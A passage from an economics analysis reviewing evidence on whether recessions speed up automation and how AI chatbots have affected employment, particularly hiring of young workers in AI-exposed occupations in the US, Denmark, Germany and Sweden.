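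Another possible reason is short-time work schemes, in which an employer cuts people's hours instead of dismissing them and the government replaces part of their lost pay. In the earlier example of labour hoarding, keeping an idle worker for six months costs $40,000 and dismissing the worker costs $30,000, so a firm that plans to use AI for the job will dismiss the worker even if the AI is no cheaper than the worker. If a scheme pays 60% of the cost of keeping the worker, that cost falls to $16,000, and dismissal makes sense only if the AI will save more than $14,000. The scheme therefore protects jobs that AI could do only slightly more cheaply, but not those where the saving is large.

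This mechanism is plausible, but the cross-country studies do not directly support it, because neither Graetz and Michaels nor Jaimovich and Siu compared countries by their dismissal rules or use of short-time work.

Management may matter too. Graetz and Michaels cite research by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, who found that American multinationals gained more productivity from information technology than European ones. Since European firms could buy the same equipment, American managers may have been more willing to reorganise work around it. That could explain why technology eliminated more routine jobs in the United States, but it does not explain why the losses came in recessions.

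Graetz and Michaels also mention another explanation, the extension of unemployment benefits in recent US recessions. Mitman and Rabinovich argue that the longer benefits slowed hiring because workers held out for higher pay. Such benefits could slow a recovery overall, but it is less clear why they would slow it most in routine-intensive industries.

European labour markets have become more flexible, and Graetz and Michaels suggest this may have helped employment there recover. Firms that can fire more easily take less risk when they hire in a recovery, but they can also cut more jobs in a slump. Flexibility alone is therefore not enough to predict how a country's employment will respond to a new technology in a recession.

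### Which jobs disappeared in 2020

When the pandemic began, many economists expected it to speed up automation, because machines do not catch viruses and employers had already sent many workers home. In *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, Chernoff and Warman identified jobs that were both easy to automate and at high risk of infection, and found that women with low to middling pay and education were the most exposed. In one case of what some economists called "forced automation", the Pennsylvania Turnpike permanently laid off about 500 toll collectors in June 2020 after switching to cashless tolls.

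Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), in *“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?*, looked for the same effect across the United States. They classed an occupation as automatable if an earlier study had put its chance of automation at 70% or more. Between January and April 2020, employment fell by 21.9% in automatable occupations and by 10.6% in the others. By August, the gap had narrowed from 11.3 percentage points to 4.2, or about 2.6 million jobs.

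Ding and Saenz Molina tentatively answered yes to the question in their title, but the virus explains their data at least as well as automation does. More than three quarters of automatable jobs could not be done from home, compared with half of the others. Among jobs that had to be done in person, automatable ones were still 5.7 points further behind in August. Among jobs that people could do from home, automatable ones were slightly ahead, even though clerical work on a computer is some of the easiest to hand over to software. The gap was also much smaller when Ding and Saenz Molina compared routine jobs with non-routine ones. They could not observe whether any employer had automated a job, and their data end four months into the recovery.

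Routine jobs did fairly well in this recession. The Philadelphia Fed's *Labor Market Recovery During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) found that the worst losses were in low-wage, non-routine service work, while manufacturing, which has many routine jobs, performed relatively well. Steijn found the same reversal in Dutch data. Low-income jobs fell by 12.3% a year during the pandemic, compared with a previous record decline of 2.4%. Middle-income jobs were roughly stable, and high-income jobs grew by 8.2% a year.

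In the Netherlands, the best predictor of an occupation's growth was whether people could do the job from home. Occupations in which everyone could do so grew by 18.5 percentage points more over two years than those in which nobody could, after allowing for other differences. Occupations with more routine work grew slightly faster, mainly because of clerical jobs that kept production and transport running. Firms adopted technology faster in this crisis, but they used it to move work online, which did not require replacing routine workers.

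### Whether the jobs came back

Two years after the 2020 recession, most American employment had returned to its old pattern. *Where Have All the Workers Gone?* (Forsythe, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) calculates the smallest share of workers who would have to change industry to restore the mix of industries from three years earlier. For example, if retail's share of jobs fell from 12% to 10% and warehousing gained the difference, the measure would be 2%. The measure for broad industries jumped in spring 2020 but was back to its normal level by June 2022. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, by contrast, the mix of industries had changed permanently.

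At a finer level of detail, Forsythe and colleagues found somewhat more movement than usual between occupations. In spring 2022, the Burning Glass Institute's *The Through the Looking Glass Recovery* counted about 100 industries that had each lost more than a tenth of their jobs. Together, these industries had accounted for 15% of pre-pandemic employment. However, some industries shrink in any two-year period, and this count does not show how unusual the losses were.

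The jobs that remained below their old level were mostly in low-skilled services, and the vacancy data suggest that workers had left them. Forsythe and colleagues found that employers in these services were advertising many more jobs and asking for fewer skills, the opposite of what Hershbein and Kahn found after the 2007–09 recession. Restaurants that had replaced their waiters with ordering screens would not have been advertising for more waiters. Overall employment per head was also slightly below its old level, which Forsythe and colleagues attribute to an ageing population and extra retirements.

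Dutch employment changed more permanently. At the end of 2023, the number of low-income jobs was still only 92.3% of its level four years earlier, while the number of high-income jobs had kept growing. Employment in jobs that software could do rose during the pandemic, then fell slightly afterwards, when workers were scarce. This decline is the opposite of what acceleration predicts.

### Recalls, public support and labour shortages

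The 2020 recession is not a straightforward refutation, because employers expected most of the workers they laid off to return. Of the Americans who had lost their jobs by April 2020, nearly 60% were on temporary layoff and not looking for other work, compared with 9% in a normal April. About half of this group were working again in May or June, and 87% of those had returned to the same industry. Alvarez's version of the reorganisation model predicts a quick return to the old pattern when firms expect a slump to be brief.

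On the other hand, closed businesses could reorganise without losing sales, the main cost that makes firms wait during a boom. Most employers still brought people back to the same kinds of work. This is some evidence against the idea that recessions speed up automation, at least for technologies that a firm could have installed within a few months. However, many closed businesses were short of cash and did not know when they would reopen, which may have kept them from reorganising.

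Government aid also kept weak firms in business. Steijn reports that it reduced Dutch bankruptcies to a record low during the pandemic, although a record number of companies closed without going bankrupt. Such aid prevents some of the closures that Caballero and Hammour's model predicts, so data from 2020 cannot be used to measure how many jobs a recession without aid would have destroyed.

The labour shortage that followed makes the recovery hard to interpret as well. By spring 2022, American employers had more vacancies per job seeker than at any time on record. A shop that installed self-checkout machines that year may have done so because it could not find cashiers, a reason to automate with or without a recession. The shortage also made it easier for people who lost jobs to machines to find other work, so total employment could recover even if employers had automated.

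## What employment data show about AI during an expansion

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after the pandemic recession ended, and the United States has not had a recession since. All the American evidence on chatbots and jobs therefore comes from an expansion. Researchers can use it to look for the weakening demand that unmasking implies, but it is a poor test of acceleration.

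### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of weakening employment is among people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure. An occupation is more exposed if a language model could at least double the speed of more of its tasks.

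Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). This shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

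The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, which resembles attrition rather than layoffs. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations, while young workers in both the most and the least exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs.

The decline is also steeper where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work through it with the model. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40.

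The 19% shortfall doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, because some young people may have moved into other work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment becomes 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18%, although all 200 people still have jobs. The real figures are similar. Exposed occupations had about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, so the 11% fall in those occupations reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that, and the total fell by 1.9%. Young workers still fell behind, since employment in every older group grew, by up to 11%.

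Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Firms in trouble may happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs, so the team compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. The estimates still point to a decline for the youngest workers, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample, and they shifted when the team improved its data processing. Earlier versions of the paper led with within-firm estimates, first 13% and then 16%, but the August 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison.

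Education could also explain some of the decline, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a sample of firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves this gap to 9 points. In the sample that begins in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The smaller estimates are better if the pandemic left new graduates with weaker skills, but if AI is best at the formal knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

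### Surveys and government records

The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, for the period from 2022 to 2024:

| Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed, in percentage points | ADP | American Community Survey |
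|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources show similar results for office industries but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the survey's weights, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimated immigration for 2024. Without weights, the survey's gap for all industries grows to 4.7 points. A decline in young people's office jobs therefore seems real, but the national gap may be much smaller than the ADP records suggest.

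Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco found a small effect in Current Population Survey data in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026). The share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone behind that drop had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The Dallas Fed also found that employment in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI had fallen by 1% since late 2022.

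Atkinson and Yamco also traced the drop to people entering the labour force, such as new graduates. These entrants' chance of going straight into a highly exposed job has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, which Atkinson and Yamco say was not typical of past business cycles. Layoffs of young workers in exposed occupations had not increased, and unemployed people in this group found work about as often as others did.

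Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment. In March 2026 they published a measure called *observed exposure*, which counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. A task counts in full if people hand it over to Claude completely and half if they do it together with Claude. By this measure, AI covers 75% of a computer programmer's work and 33% of all computer and mathematical work, though language models could in theory speed up 94% of the latter.

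The study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose occupations score zero for exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, though the method could not detect changes smaller than about 1 percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14%, a result that was barely statistically significant. The study found no such fall among older workers.

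Government employment records show a similar change in hiring. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, compared early-career workers with older workers in the same industries. Hiring of early-career workers and hiring to replace people who had left both fell abruptly when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few firms could have redesigned jobs around a chatbot within months, so the immediate fall suggests either that employers anticipated AI's effects or that something else reduced hiring in late 2022. Tucker also found some shifts that began with the pandemic.

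The Budget Lab at Yale measured how far the national mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its researchers found the mix stable, with no shift away from the jobs at greatest risk of automation, as they report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. This is good evidence against a large upheaval by mid-2025, but weaker evidence about young workers, since a fall in employment in one small age group hardly changes the national mix.

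### Danish employers that adopted AI

All these American studies rank occupations by their exposure to AI and don't show which employers use it. This can hide AI's effect on jobs. If 30% of the employers in an exposed occupation adopt AI and cut jobs by 10%, employment in the occupation falls by only 3%. When exposed jobs decline for some other reason, the decline can also be wrongly attributed to AI, even at employers that have never used it.

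*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) avoids this problem by asking workers whether their employers encouraged or banned chatbot use. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. About 43% of the workers said their employers encouraged chatbot use, and 6% said their employers banned it.

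Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total hours worked changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. Hiring, departures and the share of early-career workers also changed similarly. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers without chatbots, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

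The pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States also appears in the Danish data. Early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations was about 8% in October 2022 and fell by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024. The estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 points at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. These are 43% of workplaces, so their adoption of AI could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

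This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI adoption reduced junior hiring, at least up to the end of 2024. Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so strict employment protection probably doesn't explain the result. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and the ADP shortfall kept growing until June 2026. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much weaker form of adoption than redesigning a department. And a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later. It would count as a non-adopter, which would make the estimated effect of adoption too small.

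Like the comparisons between American cities, this one leaves out any effect common to both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard call that effect the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small, because 99.5% of workers who had not adopted chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings, and the exposed occupations kept a steady 20% share of hours worked in Denmark. The steady share supports their argument less than it seems to, since it would also stay the same if AI reduced hours by the same proportion in all occupations.

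Among Danish workers who used chatbots, 85% said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework that AI had written. The employer has no surplus workers to dismiss in a recession if these tasks are valuable, but if they merely fill the day, it has the kind of surplus that Koenders and Rogerson described in their model of firms that grow wasteful during a boom.

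### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the gap was still 18 percentage points after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The occupations that high rates hurt most, such as building trades, tend to have low AI exposure. Tucker likewise found that highly exposed industries do not respond unusually strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy. The estimates for occupations use data from before 2020 and mostly reflect the production of goods, so they may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work. However, the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

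Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and those cuts could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result for young workers. The wider pandemic boom in office jobs is harder to discount. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the reversal was roughly complete by November 2022, and a return to normal does not explain the other 17.

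Remote work is the most serious rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring, because most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. Junior employees who rarely meet their colleagues are harder to train, so firms with many remote workers may prefer experienced recruits. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure predict similar declines in junior hiring. In an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

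The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, estimates that remote work could explain 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

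Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They also looked at jobs where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ, such as bank teller and receptionist, which must be done in person but have high AI exposure. In such jobs, employment of young workers grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which remote work cannot easily explain. The two teams' results seem to differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data, and because the teams defined junior workers differently. The effects of AI and remote work may also reinforce each other, because firms that had moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

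A general slowdown in hiring could produce the same pattern with no contribution from AI or remote work. Suppose software firms recruit people at 22, shops recruit them at 18, and nobody quits. If all employers stop hiring for a year, the software firms have no new 22-year-olds, and their workforce aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The shops still have as many workers in that age group, because last year's 21-year-olds replace those who turn 26. Exposed occupations are more likely to require a degree, so they resemble the software firms. Hiring has in fact slowed for all ages since 2022. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations with few graduates, which is evidence against this explanation.

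Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) attributes the slowdown in employment growth in late 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration. When fewer people arrive, employment can grow slowly even if demand for workers hasn't weakened, so slow job growth is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers. Tariffs and immigration are a weaker explanation for the gap between occupations, because they give employers no particular reason to avoid 23-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI.

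If AI were replacing junior office workers, graduates might also do worse than other young people. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in the spring of 2026, against 4.2% for all workers (Zahn 2026, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*). But Raderman, in *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, finds that recent graduates' rate began to exceed the general rate in late 2018. A fairer comparison is with people of the same age. When Ozimek and Goldschlag compared employment rates among young people who weren't students, in EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, those without degrees had done slightly worse than graduates.

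The unemployment rate can mislead because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* attributes graduates' shrinking advantage mainly to a long-term change in how many young people without degrees are in the labour force. These figures are evidence against a crisis specific to graduates. They are weaker evidence about AI, because tellers, receptionists and customer-service staff do work that is exposed to AI but often does not require a degree.

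### Losses that do not show in the totals

A job that an employer never creates is harder to see in employment data than a layoff. The Current Population Survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. If a computer science graduate last worked in a café and cannot find work as a programmer, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker. If the graduate takes another course instead, the survey does not count them as unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco therefore did not use unemployed people's occupations to measure exposure. The same problem weakens Massenkoff and McCrory's finding on unemployment, which is why their separate result on new jobs matters.

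Gains can also hide losses. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, says that the United States creates about 30 million jobs and destroys about 29 million in a typical year. An extra 500,000 losses matched by an extra 500,000 gains would not change total employment.

Some of those gains come from AI itself. By March 2026, Goldman Sachs counted 216,000 more construction jobs in trades linked to building data centres than in 2022. That increase is small compared with the housing bubble of the 2000s, which hid the decline of manufacturing. Data-centre construction alone could not hide job losses that large today. Chip makers, power companies and shareholders who spend more when technology shares rise may support more jobs, but these are harder to count.

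### Detecting a loss of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month

In mid-2026 Briggs estimated that AI was reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000. The estimate combines industries where AI is already in use, such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. Briggs considered it a narrow shock with no large effect on the wider economy. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far (Reuters, 2026), though he saw signs that AI was replacing some younger workers.

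AI's estimated effect, a loss of about 12,000 jobs, is too small to see in a single month's figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates payroll employment from a survey of employers, and in recent years its 90% confidence interval for the monthly change has extended more than 100,000 jobs in either direction. If the survey shows a gain of 74,000 jobs, the true change could easily be a loss of 20,000 or a gain of 170,000.

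Over a year, the losses would total 120,000 to 180,000 jobs, or about 0.1% of the workforce (Briggs equates 15 million workers with 9% of the total, which implies a workforce of about 167 million). At that pace, AI would take 9 to 14 years to remove 1% of jobs.

| Quantity | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Estimated AI loss in one month | 10,000–15,000 |
| Sampling error of the monthly change | More than 100,000 either way |
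| Analysts' error in forecasting November 2026 | About 96,000 |
| Estimated AI loss in one year | 120,000–180,000 |
| Growth in payroll employment, October 2025 to October 2026 | 885,000 |
| Jobs destroyed for any reason in a typical year | About 29 million |

The same loss is larger relative to job growth. Without it, the economy would have added roughly 1.0 to 1.07 million jobs in the year to October 2026 instead of 885,000, so AI would have reduced job growth by 12 to 17%. This assumes that none of the displaced workers found other jobs. If some did, the effect on total employment would be smaller.

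Sampling error matters less over a year because the Bureau corrects its survey annually against nearly complete tax records. But even with a perfect count, measuring AI's effect would require an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without AI. A modest error in estimating the effect of lower immigration could be larger than the entire job loss from AI. Goldman's estimate has the same weakness. The bank points to technology's share of employment falling below its long-term trend, but that might have happened anyway because technology firms hired too many people in the pandemic.

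### Telling a delayed effect from a small one

An estimate of 0.1% of jobs a year is equally consistent with AI replacing few workers and with many firms being able to manage with fewer people but waiting to cut. An insurer that keeps 20 surplus clerks reports the same number of employees as it would if it still needed them, so even perfectly accurate payroll totals cannot show which explanation is right.

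Sales and output at firms that use AI would be more informative. Suppose AI saves a department a tenth of its working time and the department keeps all its staff. If it handles a tenth more work and customers pay for it, the firm needs those people. If it handles the same amount of work, the firm has surplus staff it could cut later. If AI saves no time after all, there are no job cuts to postpone. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test this because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match payrolls to measures of AI adoption because ADP removes the names of firms. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* also calls for detailed workplace data on adoption, to separate AI's effect from that of remote work.

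Replacement hiring could also show whether AI is reducing employment during an expansion. A firm that plans to need fewer clerks has good reason to leave a post empty when someone resigns, even in a boom. If firms that have reorganised around AI replace fewer leavers than similar firms that have not, cuts are already under way and a recession could speed them up. If they replace just as many, AI's effect is more likely to be small, though a recession could still speed up job losses at firms that want to keep everyone until sales fall. Tucker's finding on replacement hiring is suggestive, but it comes from comparing age groups within industries, not firms that use AI with firms that don't.

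Differences between regions may help reveal an effect of AI that the expansion hides. Since November 2022, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but only 7% in the South and 9% in the Midwest. It has fallen by about 19% in the states that use Claude most. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but heavy users of Claude may also be concentrated where technology firms cut back. A better test, like the one for the housing boom, would compare places with similar industries and AI use, only some of which have data centres under construction.

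Following the young people whom firms did not hire in 2023 and 2024 will help show whether employers postponed hiring or need fewer workers. If employers only postponed hiring, those people should enter exposed occupations in their late twenties and the gap should close. If employers need fewer workers, the gap should appear at older ages, starting with 26- to 30-year-olds. In the ADP firms observed since 2018, employment in that age group has so far fallen by about 5 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference could be due to chance.

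## What firms report, and what happens where demand is weak

The United States has not had a recession since chatbots arrived, but some firms lose customers even in an expansion, and Germany's economy has been weak since 2022. If acceleration is right, AI should reduce employment more in such firms and countries than in those where demand is strong. This is only a partial test, because a firm that loses sales while its competitors grow may be badly run, and the people it doesn't hire can look for work at those competitors.

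### German firms with falling revenue

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, provide the most direct evidence. They added questions about AI to a quarterly business survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute. In the summer of 2026, managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing, information technology, media and professional services said how they expected the availability of AI to affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. Most of these managers were probably chief executives or board members. Among firms that need entry-level staff, 63% expected no effect, 31.3% expected AI to reduce hiring and 5.5% expected it to increase hiring. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase.

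Rost and Stephany then grouped the firms by revenue. They classed a firm as declining if its revenue had fallen in the latest quarter and its manager expected another fall in the next, and as growing if both changes were increases. The figures marked "about" or "under" in this table follow from the percentages and average answers they published:

| Expected effect of AI on entry-level hiring | Declining (129 firms) | Neither (948 firms) | Growing (150 firms) |
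|---|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 41.9% | 28.5% | about 40% |
| Substantial decrease | 15.5% | 5.6% | about 6% |
| No effect | about 55% | 67% | 49% |
| Any increase | under 5% | 4.5% | 11.3% |

The pattern was similar for experienced staff, with 41.0% of declining firms and 22.6% of firms in the middle group expecting AI to reduce hiring. For both kinds of staff, the difference in average answers remained after Rost and Stephany allowed for firm size and industry.

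Growing firms were more likely than the middle group to expect AI to increase hiring, but also more likely to expect a decrease, and the two groups' average answers were about the same. Growing firms were also almost as likely as declining ones to expect some decrease. This fits poorly with acceleration, which predicts that firms put off cuts while business is good. However, declining firms were more than twice as likely as growing ones to expect a substantial decrease.

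One possible explanation comes from Aghion and Saint-Paul's model, in which firms buy improvements in good times and make disruptive ones in bad times. Growing firms may be buying AI tools that let them hire a little less, while declining firms redesign whole jobs. The survey can't confirm this, because Rost and Stephany did not ask how firms planned to make the reductions.

### Weak sales or AI

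Rost and Stephany registered their main hypotheses in advance but not this comparison, which they describe as exploratory. About 54 of the 129 declining firms expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, and 37 would have if they had answered like the middle group, so the whole gap comes from only about 17 firms. Given sampling error alone, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 22 percentage points.

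The answers are also expectations, and managers may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. Suppose a machine maker that usually hires ten trainees a year will hire only five because orders have fallen. If AI can't do any of the trainees' work, the correct answer is "no effect", but a manager who has read a lot about AI may answer "decrease". The results for experienced staff give some reason to suspect this. Managers generally expected AI to affect juniors more, yet the gap between declining and middle firms was larger for experienced staff (18 points) than for juniors (13 points). That looks more like general pessimism about hiring than a judgement about what AI can do, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

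Even at firms with rising revenue, about 40% of managers expected AI to reduce hiring. This is evidence that managers' expectations about AI did not simply reflect their sales.

AI may also be causing some firms to decline. A translation agency whose customers have switched to chatbots has falling revenue and needs fewer translators. It would appear in the survey as a declining firm that expects AI to reduce hiring, but its case involves no recession or postponed decision. Rost and Stephany allowed for differences between four broad industries, but these are too broad to separate a translation agency from a tax adviser.

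### Past and expected effects in other surveys

Executives elsewhere also expect AI to reduce employment more in the future than it has so far. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment over the past three years, but firms expected AI to cut their employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three, while raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. So they planned to use about half of the productivity gain to produce more. A firm that can't sell more would need 1.4% fewer workers instead of 0.7%. The same AI could therefore eliminate more jobs when demand is weak, even if no firm has postponed anything.

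Few German managers say they already use AI instead of hiring entry-level employees. In Rost and Stephany's main experiment, managers imagined a lasting need for more capacity, either for standardised tasks such as maintaining data or for tasks requiring judgement. They then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. On a five-point scale, they were half a point less likely to do so for tasks requiring judgement. Only 7.6% answered that they already did this for standardised tasks, and 4.8% for tasks requiring judgement.

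Employers who have stopped hiring juniors seldom give AI as the reason. The Munich-based ifo Institute and the job site Stepstone found that 29% of German personnel managers were hiring no entry-level staff (ifo Institut, *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein*, 2026). Of these, 38% said they did not need staff and only 4%, or about 1% of all the personnel managers, cited AI or automation.

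The two German surveys asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Rost and Stephany named AI in the question and asked about the next two years, whereas ifo and Stepstone asked for the reasons behind a current decision. Some of the managers who said they needed no new staff may have needed none because AI had made their existing employees faster. The 4% therefore probably underestimates AI's effect, while the 31.3% in the ZEW survey refers to the next two years rather than the present.

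### Young workers in weak European economies

German employers again became more reluctant to hire in November 2026, after three months of improvement, according to ifo Institut's *Unternehmen planen mit weniger Personal (November 2026)* (2026), so Germany is a good place to look for an interaction between weak demand and AI. Melanie Arntz, Michele Dinelli and Oliver Schlenker of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the German employment agency, compared occupations with high and low AI exposure, and IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) summarises their results.

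Since 2022, full-time employment has grown more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, by almost 6 percentage points among people aged 30 to 39 and about 5 points among those aged 40 to 64. Among people aged 20 to 29, employment fell by 1.2 points more in the highly exposed occupations. The link between exposure and young people's employment was small enough to be due to chance, though it strengthened over time. The weak economy had a much larger effect. Young people's employment fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations concentrated in struggling sectors, and Schlenker concluded that AI had probably played a minor part.

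This conclusion leaves acceleration open, because it compares AI and the weak economy as separate causes. Under acceleration they work together. Suppose young people's employment changes like this:

| | Low AI exposure | High AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Growing sectors | 0% | 0% |
| Weak sectors | −3% | −7% |

In the weak sectors, exposure to AI more than doubles the job loss. But a researcher who looked only at averages would call the weak economy the main cause and AI a minor one. If the four groups are the same size, employment falls by 5 points more in weak sectors than in growing ones, and by only 2 points more in exposed occupations than in others.

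The IAB did find a possible sign of this in manufacturing, which has suffered badly in the German downturn. Young people's employment there did worse in occupations with higher AI exposure. But the same pattern appeared among occupations that do not usually require a degree, a group not defined by weak demand. Manufacturing also differs from other industries in many ways besides its sales.

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so researchers can compare hiring after each event. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4.6 million job advertisements. After the rate rise, advertisements for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this second fall could be due to chance. With a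 different measure of AI exposure, more of the fall came after ChatGPT, so the result depends partly on how researchers score occupations.

Employment records show that in the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 5.5% lower relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 was 1.3% higher. The decline among the youngest group resembles the one in American payroll data. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that the groups' employment trends already differed before ChatGPT, although the earlier trend for young workers ran in the opposite direction. They also could not observe which employers used AI.

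Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employer in the same month, so a fall in sales that hits all of an employer's occupations equally can't explain their result. But they did not report whether exposed jobs shrank more at employers whose sales were falling, as we would expect if weak demand accelerates AI's effect on employment. Swedish job protection complicates the result further because it gives employers a reason to dismiss their newest staff first. Finland's economy was also weak in these years, but they cite Finnish research that used the same method and found no such effect on young workers, so weak demand and access to chatbots are evidently not enough to produce the decline everywhere.

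For the euro area as a whole, two European Central Bank economists tested whether young people's employment was weaker than the state of the economy would normally imply. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026), in *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, estimated an equation of the form

*e*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*g*ₜ + *c*·*g*ₜ₋₁ + *d*·*e*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ,

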